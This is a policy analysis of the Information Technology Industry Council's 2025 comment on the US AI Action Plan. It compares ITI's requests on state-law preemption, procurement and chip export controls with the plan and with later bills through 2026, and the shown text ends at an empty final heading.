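# ITI's 2025 comment to the White House on the US AI Action Plan

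## ITI, its 2025 filing and the plan that followed

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association of technology companies. In early 2025 it responded to a White House request for ideas for a national artificial intelligence (AI) plan. ITI asked, among other things, for federal law to override state AI laws (preemption), simpler government purchasing of AI and more worker training. The White House published the plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025. Readers can compare ITI's requests with the plan's text to see where they agree, but it is much harder to establish whether ITI contributed to that agreement.

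### The association and its members

ITI began in Chicago in 1916 as the National Association of Office Appliance Manufacturers and took its present name in 1994. Its members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Amazon and Apple, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). A 2022 list also included companies outside software and chips, such as Toyota, Visa and Ernst & Young. ITI has a "public sector team" that presses for better government purchasing policies at federal, state and local level, according to the profile in *Information Technology Industry Council* by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers.

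Some members also wrote to the White House themselves. The Hill reported on a 15-page response from OpenAI, and Just Security listed Google among the respondents. The rules allowed one response per institution, and an association is a separate institution from its members. Filing separately lets a company ask for whatever suits its own business, whereas an association has to find positions that competitors can share, which tends to make its requests general. A company can also leave a subject to the association if it would rather not lead on it.

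ITI can take a position without every member agreeing. When Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 over bills on chip exports, an ITI spokesperson told Axios that the association was defending the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership". A request in the 2025 filing is likewise best read as something most members could accept, not as proof that any particular member, such as OpenAI or Nvidia, wanted it.

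### From executive order to plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy and called for an action plan within 180 days (AI Law Wiki, *America's AI Action Plan*). The president's science adviser, his AI and crypto "czar" and the National Security Advisor were to lead the work.

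The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) followed on 6 February. A request for information is a public notice in which an agency invites comments before it decides on a policy. The agency does not have to follow them, and here the government promised only to take them "into consideration". The foundation's coordination office for networking and information technology research (NITRD) issued the notice on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office asked for concrete policy actions and suggested some twenty subjects, from chips, data centres and energy to procurement, intellectual property and export controls. Responses could run to 15 pages and were due by 15 March.

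Two details of the notice are relevant to who shaped the plan. Officials had already decided that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI development. Respondents also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents of their comments "without attribution", so the drafters had no duty to credit any respondent whose ideas they used.

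Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025) reported an early count on 21 March. OSTP published the comments in April, on the 24th according to NITRD (2025), and the White House (2025) then put the number at over 10,000. The final count on NITRD's official page is 10,068, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request.

The plan came out on 23 July, exactly six months after the executive order. David Sacks, the AI and crypto czar, developed it with OSTP, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). The White House divides it into three pillars, which Katten lists as Accelerating Innovation, Building American AI Infrastructure, and Leading in International Diplomacy and Security. The White House counts over 90 federal policy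 actions in the plan. Lawyers at Akin Gump, in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), counted over 100 directives, so the total evidently depends on how one divides the text.

Trump issued three executive orders alongside the plan, and the difference in legal force is considerable. The plan sets out its proposals under headings that read "Recommended Policy Actions", as the text in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows. An executive order, by contrast, binds federal agencies within the limits of presidential power, a point IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made in its analysis of the two. The three orders covered these subjects:

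- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first.
- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" speeds up approvals for AI data centres.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" sets up a programme to sell American AI abroad.

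In the plan, the White House recommended new procurement guidelines under which the government would contract only with developers whose models are objective. Agencies could have delayed acting on that recommendation or done nothing, but the first order made it an instruction. The export order had a similar effect. By October 2025 the International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, was asking the public for comments on how to carry it out.

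The American Action Forum, a think tank, went further and argued that the plan's steps to protect AI innovation would be unenforceable unless Congress acted. That argument is too sweeping for matters the president already controls, like what agencies buy, but much stronger for anything that reaches beyond the federal government, such as ITI's request on state laws.

### What ITI sent

MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, described ITI's filing together with one from the Alliance for Digital Innovation (ADI), another industry group. It mistakenly reported that both went to the Office of Management and Budget, which had no part in the request. The notice directed comments to the NITRD office at the National Science Foundation, which collected them for OSTP, a different White House body.

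MeriTalk gave no date, signatory or page count for the filing. If the filing followed the notice's rules, it arrived between 6 February and 15 March 2025 and was no more than 15 pages long. Comparable associations wrote in the last days of that period. TechNet (2025), a network of technology chief executives, sent an 11-page letter on 11 March, signed by its president, Linda Moore. The software association BSA posted its comments on 12 March, and the US Chamber of Commerce published its letter on 14 March.

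ITI argued that the United States would benefit from a "holistic framework to support both innovation and investment in the technology" that also kept overregulation in check. It wanted the administration to work with Congress on federal AI legislation, partly because it feared "a tidal wave of state legislative activity" if the federal government did not act. Its position comes closer to one light set of national rules than to no rules at all, but the word "holistic" leaves open what those rules would require of a company.

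MeriTalk reported that, on security, ITI promoted AI as a means of automated defence and asked the administration to support cryptography, secure methods of training models, and tools that detect AI-assisted cyberattacks. On workers, ITI wanted education and reskilling programmes, incentives for companies to develop talent, and cooperation between universities, industry and government. MeriTalk also reported that ITI and ADI asked for faster procurement, better access to federal datasets, partnerships between government and business, and regulation in line with industry best practice.

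MeriTalk's article discusses ITI and ADI together, but it was ADI that proposed using micro-purchases and simplified acquisition thresholds (rules that let agencies make smaller purchases with less paperwork) and suggested forums and workshops for officials and industry. The article does not link ITI to either idea.

ITI sent OSTP at least two more comments on AI that year. One, in May, concerned research strategy, as Edwards reported in *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* (2025). Smith described the other in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (2025). That comment dates from October, three months after the plan, so it cannot have influenced the plan.

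### ITI's reaction to the plan

Jason Oxman, ITI's president and chief executive, welcomed the plan in a statement included in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a page of endorsements published the day after the plan. He called the plan "a blueprint to usher in a new era of U.S. AI dominance" and particularly praised its provisions on energy production and infrastructure for AI, support for exporting "the full stack of American AI technologies" (chips, models, software and applications together), and faster adoption of AI in government and business. He also approved of the plan's directives to agencies. He asked policymakers to invest in modernising government technology and to draw on industry's expertise as agencies carried out the plan.

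Oxman did not mention state laws, although ITI had warned about them in its filing. He also left out workforce training, cybersecurity, federal datasets and technical standards, the last of which both TechNet and BSA had raised. These omissions may not mean much, since statements of congratulation are short and the White House was collecting praise. Still, others on the same page did bring up the states. Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce commended the plan for addressing "conflicting state-level laws". Oxman's silence could equally reflect disappointment with what the plan offered on the subject or a wish to keep the message simple.

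Oxman also did not claim that the plan reflected ITI's advice, though several other organizations said it reflected theirs. Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors was pleased that the plan included several of its recommendations, and BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, said the plan "advances key BSA recommendations for AI talent".

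### Why agreement does not prove influence

The letters from an AI laboratory, a software lobby and the nation's wholesalers overlapped, so all three could see their own requests in the plan. ITI's requests also overlap with theirs.

On workforce training, ITI asked for education, reskilling and a "talent pipeline". TechNet asked for investment in science and technology education from early childhood onward, and for effective workforce programmes designed with its members. BSA's *US* (2025), a summary of its comments, lists stronger education and workforce development among five main recommendations. If the plan contains training programmes, that alone supports each association's claim to have influenced them about equally.

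The result is the same for government purchasing, except that TechNet's requests were far more specific. ITI wanted the process streamlined, and BSA wanted agencies to adopt AI more efficiently and securely. TechNet asked agencies to move away from cost-plus contracts (which reimburse a supplier's costs and add a fee), buy AI components separately, and simplify the accreditation of cloud-based AI tools. Almost any procurement reform would satisfy ITI's general request, so a match between it and the plan is weaker evidence than a match with one of TechNet's details would be.

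On regulation, the most likely common source is the administration itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *USCC AI Action Plan 31425* (2025) recommended first taking stock of existing laws and then filling the gaps according to risk. In support, it quoted Vice President Vance's warning, given in Paris a few weeks earlier, that overregulation would deter innovators. ITI similarly presented state legislation as a threat to the administration's "stated goals". Both appealed to what the White House already wanted, so a light-touch plan would probably have appeared even if neither had written. OpenAI had also urged a "holistic approach", according to The Hill, using an adjective that ITI favoured.

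Better evidence of influence would be a request that few others made, that officials had not already announced, and that then appeared in the plan in recognisable form. TechNet's letter contains possible examples, including "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits and a reserve corps of digital specialists for federal agencies. MeriTalk reported nothing this specific from ITI's filing. ITI's security requests come closest, but TechNet made a similar request for technical work to protect AI models from theft and exploitation. Comparing published texts cannot settle whether ITI influenced the plan, though drafts or correspondence from inside the White House could.

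Critics of the plan were more certain of industry's influence. On 22 July, the day before the plan was published, a coalition of labour, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan", as MLex reported in *Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan* (2025). The organisers said the coalition had more than 90 groups, but the announcement by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, lists 88. The institute's directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. The coalition complained that the industry had submitted a "wishlist" to drafters with deep connections to Silicon Valley, venture capital and defence technology. It also pointed to the industry's recent attempt to get a ten-year exemption from state AI laws, which had failed in Congress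 by 99 votes to 1.

Lobbying figures give the complaint some support. A news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites research by the campaign group Issue One, which found that eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025 by that point. Meta alone spent $13.8 million, and Nvidia's spending was 388% higher than a year earlier. The spending is evidence of access and effort, but it does not connect any company to a particular line of the plan.

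The coalition made its charge before it could read the final text, so the charge is about whom the drafters listened to. The coalition did not single out ITI. Its members could also answer the request for information, and one of the 88, the Center for Democracy & Technology, did. The critics doubted that all 10,068 answers counted equally. They may well be right, but industry groups that claim credit and opponents who assign blame both have reasons to make industry's influence look large, and neither offered evidence on how the drafters used ITI's letter.

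### Four labels for the comparison

Four labels describe how the plan's text compares with each of ITI's requests.

- *Matched*: the plan recommends what ITI asked for, in substance if not in the same words.
- *Partly matched*: the plan takes up the request but covers only some of it, or pursues the aim by a weaker or different means.
- *Absent*: the plan has no recommendation on the point.
- *Contradicted*: the plan recommends something that runs against the request.

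The labels apply to the plan's text of 23 July 2025. Later action by agencies or Congress does not change them, even if it fulfils a request that was absent from the plan or fails to carry out one that the plan matched. No label implies that ITI caused the result.

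## The request that federal law override state AI laws

ITI asked the administration to work with Congress on federal AI legislation, warning that state laws could undermine the White House's goals of "avoiding the overregulation of AI and promoting technological preeminence", according to MeriTalk. The "tidal wave" ITI feared consisted mostly of proposed laws. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* reported that industry groups writing to the White House that spring often cited a count of nearly 800 AI-related bills in state legislatures, though not all of those bills placed requirements on private companies. MeriTalk named Colorado and Utah as examples of states that had already passed AI regulations.

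MeriTalk reported nothing from ITI about which state laws Congress should override or which federal rules should replace them. The word "pre-empt" is MeriTalk's paraphrase, and in ordinary use it can mean acting first. Oxman, ITI's president, was more explicit on another occasion, when he urged Trump and Congress to set a national standard that preempts state AI laws, as reported in MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*.

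The missing details matter because preemption can take very different forms. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject without setting federal rules, replace state laws with federal ones, or set a federal minimum that states may exceed (floor preemption). Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Congress has had to decide whether and how to preempt state law for many new technologies over the past century.

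Other respondents were more precise. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted Congress to "fully preempt" state laws on developing and deploying frontier (most advanced) AI models, while leaving states to fill gaps and deal with local concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*. Companies also disagreed about what a federal law should contain. ITI's "holistic framework" could describe either OpenAI's proposal for a voluntary partnership with the government or IBM's position that any legislation should require transparency and documentation.

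### Why the plan could not grant the request

Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress passes federal statutes, and federal agencies can sometimes override state rules, but only with powers Congress has given them. A White House plan made up of recommendations cannot cancel a state statute, so the most the administration could have offered ITI in the plan was a commitment to seek a law from Congress.

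Congress had just rejected one version of the idea. The House's moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pressed for a moratorium in the Senate, where its supporters tied it to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. On 1 July 2025, in the last hours of work on the budget bill that contained it, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors had publicly opposed it, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) statement in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*.

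The House text would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without supplying federal rules in their place, so a senator who favoured a national AI law with real requirements could easily have voted with the 99. Opponents often read too much into the vote by citing it as a rejection of preemption in general. ITI had asked for federal regulation, so the Senate did not reject its request as such. But the vote did show that preemption would need far more support than it had that summer.

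Three weeks later, at the event announcing the plan, Trump called for one federal standard instead of separate regulation by each of the 50 states, the National Law Review reported. His remark was closer to ITI's request than anything in the plan.

### What the White House did instead

The White House's plan addressed state AI laws through federal funding. It recommended that the Office of Management and Budget work with agencies that have "AI-related discretionary funding programs". Those agencies should consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" when they award funds, and limit the funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The White House added that the federal government should not interfere with "states' rights to pass prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan's text appears in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by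 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

The plan has no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one. CFO Dive noted that it also does not specify which funds count as AI-related, leaving agencies broad discretion. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the deterrent effect would depend on how broadly the administration read "AI-related". He suspected that the money at stake would grow as the government adopted more AI.

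The White House also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. This is closer to legal preemption than the funding condition is, since a finding of interference could be a first step towards overriding a state rule. However, its legal basis is weaker. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, told Engadget for *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* that claiming FCC authority over AI extends the act "beyond all recognition", because the commission has not traditionally regulated even websites or social media.

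Colorado makes a good example of how the funding condition might work. In July 2025 it had an AI law due to take effect the following year. Utah, Texas, Virginia and California had considered similar legislation, but with different or "less aggressive approaches", according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress*. Suppose Colorado had applied for a discretionary federal grant to bring AI tools into rural hospitals, and that its law would have required extra checks on those tools:

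1. The federal agency would decide whether the grant programme was AI-related. If not, the condition would not apply.
2. It would then judge whether Colorado's checks might make the grant less effective, for example by delaying the hospitals' use of the tools.
3. If it thought they might, it could reduce the award or refuse it, provided the law governing the grant allowed this.

Colorado would lose money but keep its law, so a company selling AI tools in Denver would still have to obey it. An agency would find it harder to object to Utah's law, which deals mainly with disclosure and consumer protection and which legislators had narrowed that year.

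ITI's members gain nothing from Colorado losing a grant unless the threat of that loss persuades Colorado to relax its AI law or discourages another state from passing one. Federal preemption would have freed them from the state requirements directly.

ITI's request is therefore *partly matched*. The White House shared ITI's concern about state laws but chose a weaker means of dealing with them. Two of the five actions under the plan's heading on red tape deal specifically with state AI regulation, which was ITI's reason for wanting federal legislation. One could still argue for *absent*, because none of the five involves asking Congress to pass anything.

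### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for a single rule is cost. In its *Comments to the US Justice Department Regarding State Laws* (2025), the think tank ITIF, which is separate from ITI, cites its own 2022 estimate that businesses would pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year to comply with other states' laws if all 50 states passed their own comprehensive privacy laws. ITIF also described the effect of a single state's law in Illinois, which began requiring written consent in 2008 for the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints. The lawsuits that followed deterred some companies from offering certain services.

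These figures support ITI's argument only by analogy, because they are for privacy laws. They are also based on every state passing a law, and they include the costs to business but not the benefits to the people the laws protect. Differing state AI laws would probably still raise costs in the same way, because a company that offers one model nationwide has to track each state's definitions and paperwork or apply the strictest state's rules everywhere.

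The constitutional argument rests on that second possibility. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* argues that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce, and that Congress should stop state AI mandates from reaching beyond the state's borders. On this view, a strict law in California or Colorado is a national problem because it affects people in other states, who cannot vote on it.

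### Objections from EPIC and the ACLU

Privacy and civil liberties groups objected to the plan over the protections people could lose and over the president's authority.

In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that the plan included elements of the moratorium the Senate had just voted down. EPIC also objected to the White House's call for a review of Biden-era enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. It feared that a broad reading of the review would put business interests ahead of consumer protection. If states pulled back at the same time, consumers could lose both state and federal protection. The ACLU argued that people would lose protection from "biased and erroneous AI tools", and that the communities most exposed to algorithmic discrimination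 would be harmed most.

The ACLU said that Trump was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress". Venzke expanded on this in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (2025), noting how soon the plan had followed the Senate vote. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) more cautiously reported that the policy was "ripe for legal challenges", and that their outcome would depend on which funds the administration withheld and how agencies asserted preemption.

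The legal objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to some uses of the policy than to others. The White House told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". An agency already allowed to consider whether a state can use a grant well could reasonably consider whether a state rule would interfere with that use. Cutting unrelated funds to punish a state for its AI law would be much harder to defend.

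Industry groups respond to concerns about lost protections by saying they want one set of rules, not an absence of rules. The American Bankers Association told the White House that without standards, companies would scramble like "crabs in a bucket" for an advantage over their competitors, IAPP reported. CCIA kept a role for the states. Some supporters of the plan also saw the funding condition as an incentive more than a threat. In the White House collection of endorsements, Alliance for the Future said that states with "clear, effective AI policies" would be better placed for federal support.

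This answer works only if the federal rules protect people about as well as the state laws they replace. The ten-year moratorium did not meet this condition because it contained no replacement for the state laws. ITI's request might have met it, depending on the details of a framework that ITI had described only in general terms.

### From the plan to the end of 2026

Smith reported that ITI sent OSTP further recommendations in October 2025, calling for a coordinated federal framework and the modernisation of outdated AI policies. Smith's description could refer to a framework that overrides state laws or one that only coordinates federal agencies.

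Republicans in Congress tried again the next month. On 17 November, news broke that House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025), writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Trump publicly backed the idea the following day. The attempt failed because neither the bipartisan group drafting the bill nor the wider Senate supported it, and prominent Republican governors again opposed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*.

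Unable to act through Congress, the White House prepared an executive order. One draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", though a president has no power to eliminate state laws. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December, nine months after ITI's filing. According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), the order directed officials, among other things, to develop a legislative framework for Congress. This committed the administration to the approach ITI had recommended.

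The White House released the framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard in their place. Daily Herald's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* listed the framework's main subjects as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework the same day and said they would work with Democrats.

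This was much closer to ITI's request than the July 2025 plan because it combined preemption with federal rules. The administration defended it by pointing to Colorado's AI law and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). Sacks, the AI czar, complained of 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures that year. But Congress would still have to decide which burdens are "undue", which is as unclear as the meaning of "prudent" in the plan.

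Later proposals were more limited. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft Great American AI Act that would preempt state AI laws for three years rather than ten. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that the draft still alarmed state lawmakers. In October, Londono (2026) responded to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, he argued that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it was a "unifying, preemptive statute".

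In November another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adopted floor preemption, which would set a national minimum but let states keep stricter rules. This answers much of the objection about lost protections. It would also give ITI's members less than they wanted, because companies would still face different requirements in the stricter states, which are the ones industry complains about most.

ITI (2026) announced a "Federal Frontier AI Safety Framework" on 7 December, presenting it as the technology industry's proposal for a unified approach to regulating frontier AI. ITI timed the release for the 120th Congress, which takes office in January 2027. The new proposal has safety in its title, whereas in early 2025 ITI had argued for federal action mainly as a defence against overregulation by the states.

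## Export controls and the sale of American AI abroad

Export controls limit where ITI's members can sell abroad by requiring a government licence to send certain goods or technology to other countries. In March 2025, when responses to OSTP were due, US controls covered the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. A new rule was due to add the most advanced AI models soon afterwards.

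### The rules in early 2025

According to a letter to Congress from FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tougher policy on China, the first Trump administration restricted China's access to equipment for making leading-edge chips, and the Biden administration extended the controls to the chips themselves. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds. A year later, the Commerce Department tightened the thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20, which still needed no licence in March 2025.

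The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule extended chip licensing to almost the whole world and sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, would have a national quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 top-end chips through 2027.
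- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect the Commerce Department to refuse a licence.

Small orders did not count towards the quotas, and cloud companies that met security standards could apply for larger allowances. An American cloud company with such an allowance had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country with a quota. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models.

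Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so the quotas never took effect.

### ITI's position before the plan

MeriTalk's short article on ITI's filing and one other reports no request from ITI about export controls. The article covers only part of each filing, so the omission is weak evidence that ITI made no such request. ITI may well have raised the subject, since OSTP had suggested it to respondents.

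ITI had already objected to the Diffusion Rule in December 2024, while it was still a draft, in a letter signed with TechNet, CCIA, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). In the letter, posted by SIIA (2024), the associations urged the Biden administration to reconsider the draft and work with industry on a replacement. They warned of "inadvertently empowering adversaries or stifling American innovation". They accepted the goal of protecting national security, so their objection was to these particular controls and how officials had drafted them.

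Neither half of the plan's export policy can be labeled in the strict sense, because no relevant request in the filing is known. The two labels below are provisional and instead compare the plan with the December 2024 letter.

### Selling the full stack to allies

The White House wanted friendly countries to buy the full stack of American AI, the policy Oxman had praised. It reasoned that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to its rivals. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department collect proposals from groups of companies and that other agencies help close the deals.

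The executive order of the same day gave the department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program, which works roughly as follows:

1. Companies form a consortium and propose a package that includes hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming.
2. They name the countries they want to sell to and the federal support they need.
3. The Commerce Department chooses priority packages in consultation with other departments.
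4. The chosen consortia get help from federal agencies, which can include loans and loan guarantees.

The consortia still have to follow export controls. Under the plan, deals also had to meet security requirements approved by the US government. Mondaq's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* links these requirements to policy statements the Commerce Department issued on 13 May, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The requirements and the statements both aimed to spread American AI without weakening national security.

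Export promotion is provisionally rated *matched*. The Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips to many friendly countries, but the White House instead proposed to help American companies sell to them. The programme goes further than the letter, in which the associations mainly wanted the government to stop restricting such sales.

### Keeping chips from rivals

The other half of the policy was to deny advanced computing power to China and other adversaries. The White House made four main recommendations:

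- The Commerce Department should work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers divert chips, and step up checks in those countries.
- Officials should explore, with industry, features that verify an AI chip's location.
- The Commerce Department should write new controls on components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules covered the main machines but left out many of their parts.
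- Allies should adopt matching controls and not sell what American companies may not. If they refused, the United States could use tariffs or apply its own rules to foreign products made with American technology.

This half is provisionally rated *partly matched*. The White House did not revive the quotas, and it included industry in the work on location verification, which fits the associations' call for collaboration. But it also recommended new controls and pressure on allies, which the associations had not sought. A rating of *contradicted* would be too strong, because the associations had not opposed controls on China as such.

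### Lost markets and military risk

Industry's objection to broad controls is most persuasive when the controls apply to countries that are not adversaries. Suppose a data-centre company in Poland needed more chips than the Diffusion Rule's quota allowed. It could wait for a licence or buy Chinese chips. If it bought Chinese chips, its engineers would write software for them, and switching back would be expensive. The American chipmaker would lose that order and later ones, and have less money to spend on its next design. American cloud and model companies might lose the customer too.

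On 8 September 2025, ITI (2025) also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a Senate proposal to give American buyers priority over buyers in China for advanced chips. It called the proposal "overly broad" and said it would strain the limited resources of the Commerce Department's export bureau, which handles licensing. Citing the AI Action Plan, ITI argued that the act would make it harder for the administration to promote American leadership in AI. Congress left the act out of that year's defence law. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

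Supporters of export controls start from the military uses of computing power. In *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter to House leaders published by the Foundation for American Innovation, three conservative groups called advanced computing critical to intelligence, cyber warfare and weapons systems. A laboratory with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users, and China cannot easily make up the shortage without the best chipmaking machines. FDD Action credited the existing controls with making Chinese AI laboratories less competitive, but thought China could still catch up through smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, allies' weak controls on equipment, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

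These arguments largely concern different buyers, which is why the White House could accept both. The argument about lost markets is weaker for China because Beijing limits what its companies buy, so American suppliers could lose Chinese customers even if Washington allowed every sale. Lawfare noted that China had "simultaneously approved and throttled imports" of the chips Congress was debating.

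Countries between the two camps are harder to deal with. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). More full-stack exports to such countries would put more chips within reach of Chinese companies, unless the seller or the government checks who rents them.

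### Why Anthropic left ITI

In early 2026 the administration loosened its policy on China with rules that let Nvidia and AMD sell fairly advanced chips there, subject to a 25% fee on the exporters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. This was hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of denying adversaries advanced computing power. Members of Congress from both parties were already backing bills to reduce the president's discretion.

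The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three of these bills between January and April:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it licensed sales of sensitive chips to adversary countries, and give Congress time to review them. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills.
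- The Chip Security Act would require companies to have a way of detecting whether smugglers had diverted their exported AI chips. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 0.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A committee text of April 2026 from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) called for controls under which officials would normally refuse licences for exports to key Chinese chip factories. Companies would also need a licence to service equipment there.

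By July, senators planned to attach all three bills to the defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year, so a measure inside it is much more likely to become law than one on its own. Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that ITI wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees on 3 September, asking them to remove the three bills. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets. It called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity", although the Act's supporters had already cut it from two years.

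The complaint about delay is partly justified, since Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year. But delay is much of what supporters of the controls want, because a Chinese laboratory that gets a chip 18 months late is training on older hardware than its American competitors.

Anthropic supports all three bills and resigned from ITI over the letter. Curi first reported the resignation on 8 September. An ITI spokesperson replied, "Our membership is aligned that these bills undermine the American tech stack," and added that the wider business community shared this view.

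ITI could call its members "aligned" only because Anthropic, the one known dissenter, had left. Still, Anthropic was just one of about 80 members, according to the figure ITI's Mike Flynn gave the Senate Banking Committee in June (Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Nvidia and Anthropic also have different commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips and loses customers under tighter controls, whereas Anthropic buys chips and competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls would hold back. Each company therefore had a business reason as well as a policy reason for its position.

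The White House's position was less clear. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bills, but Curi wrote that they had entered the Senate package after "White House technical assistance". Such assistance usually means help with the wording and is not an endorsement.

### Location checks in the plan and in the Chip Security Act

Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act is closest to a specific recommendation in the plan, in which the White House suggested that officials "explore" location verification. The bill would oblige the commerce secretary to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips within a year of its becoming law. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

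The bill sets a firmer deadline than the plan but allows more flexibility in the method. The committee's March 2026 text, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. One option is to send a chip a signal and time its reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. A slow reply is less informative, because the network may be congested. Another option is to inspect the buyer's premises periodically, which requires no tracking technology in the chip. American Compass therefore overstated the requirement when it said the bill would mandate "location verification technology".

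Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, pointed out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before inspectors arrived. Her point is sound, though the Commerce Department could fix the problem by requiring surprise visits.

ITI could welcome the plan and oppose this bill without contradicting itself, since a study of location checks costs its members little, while requiring the checks by law could cost them a lot. The added cost may now be smaller for Nvidia, because in late November 2026 it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal.

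### The three bills in December 2026

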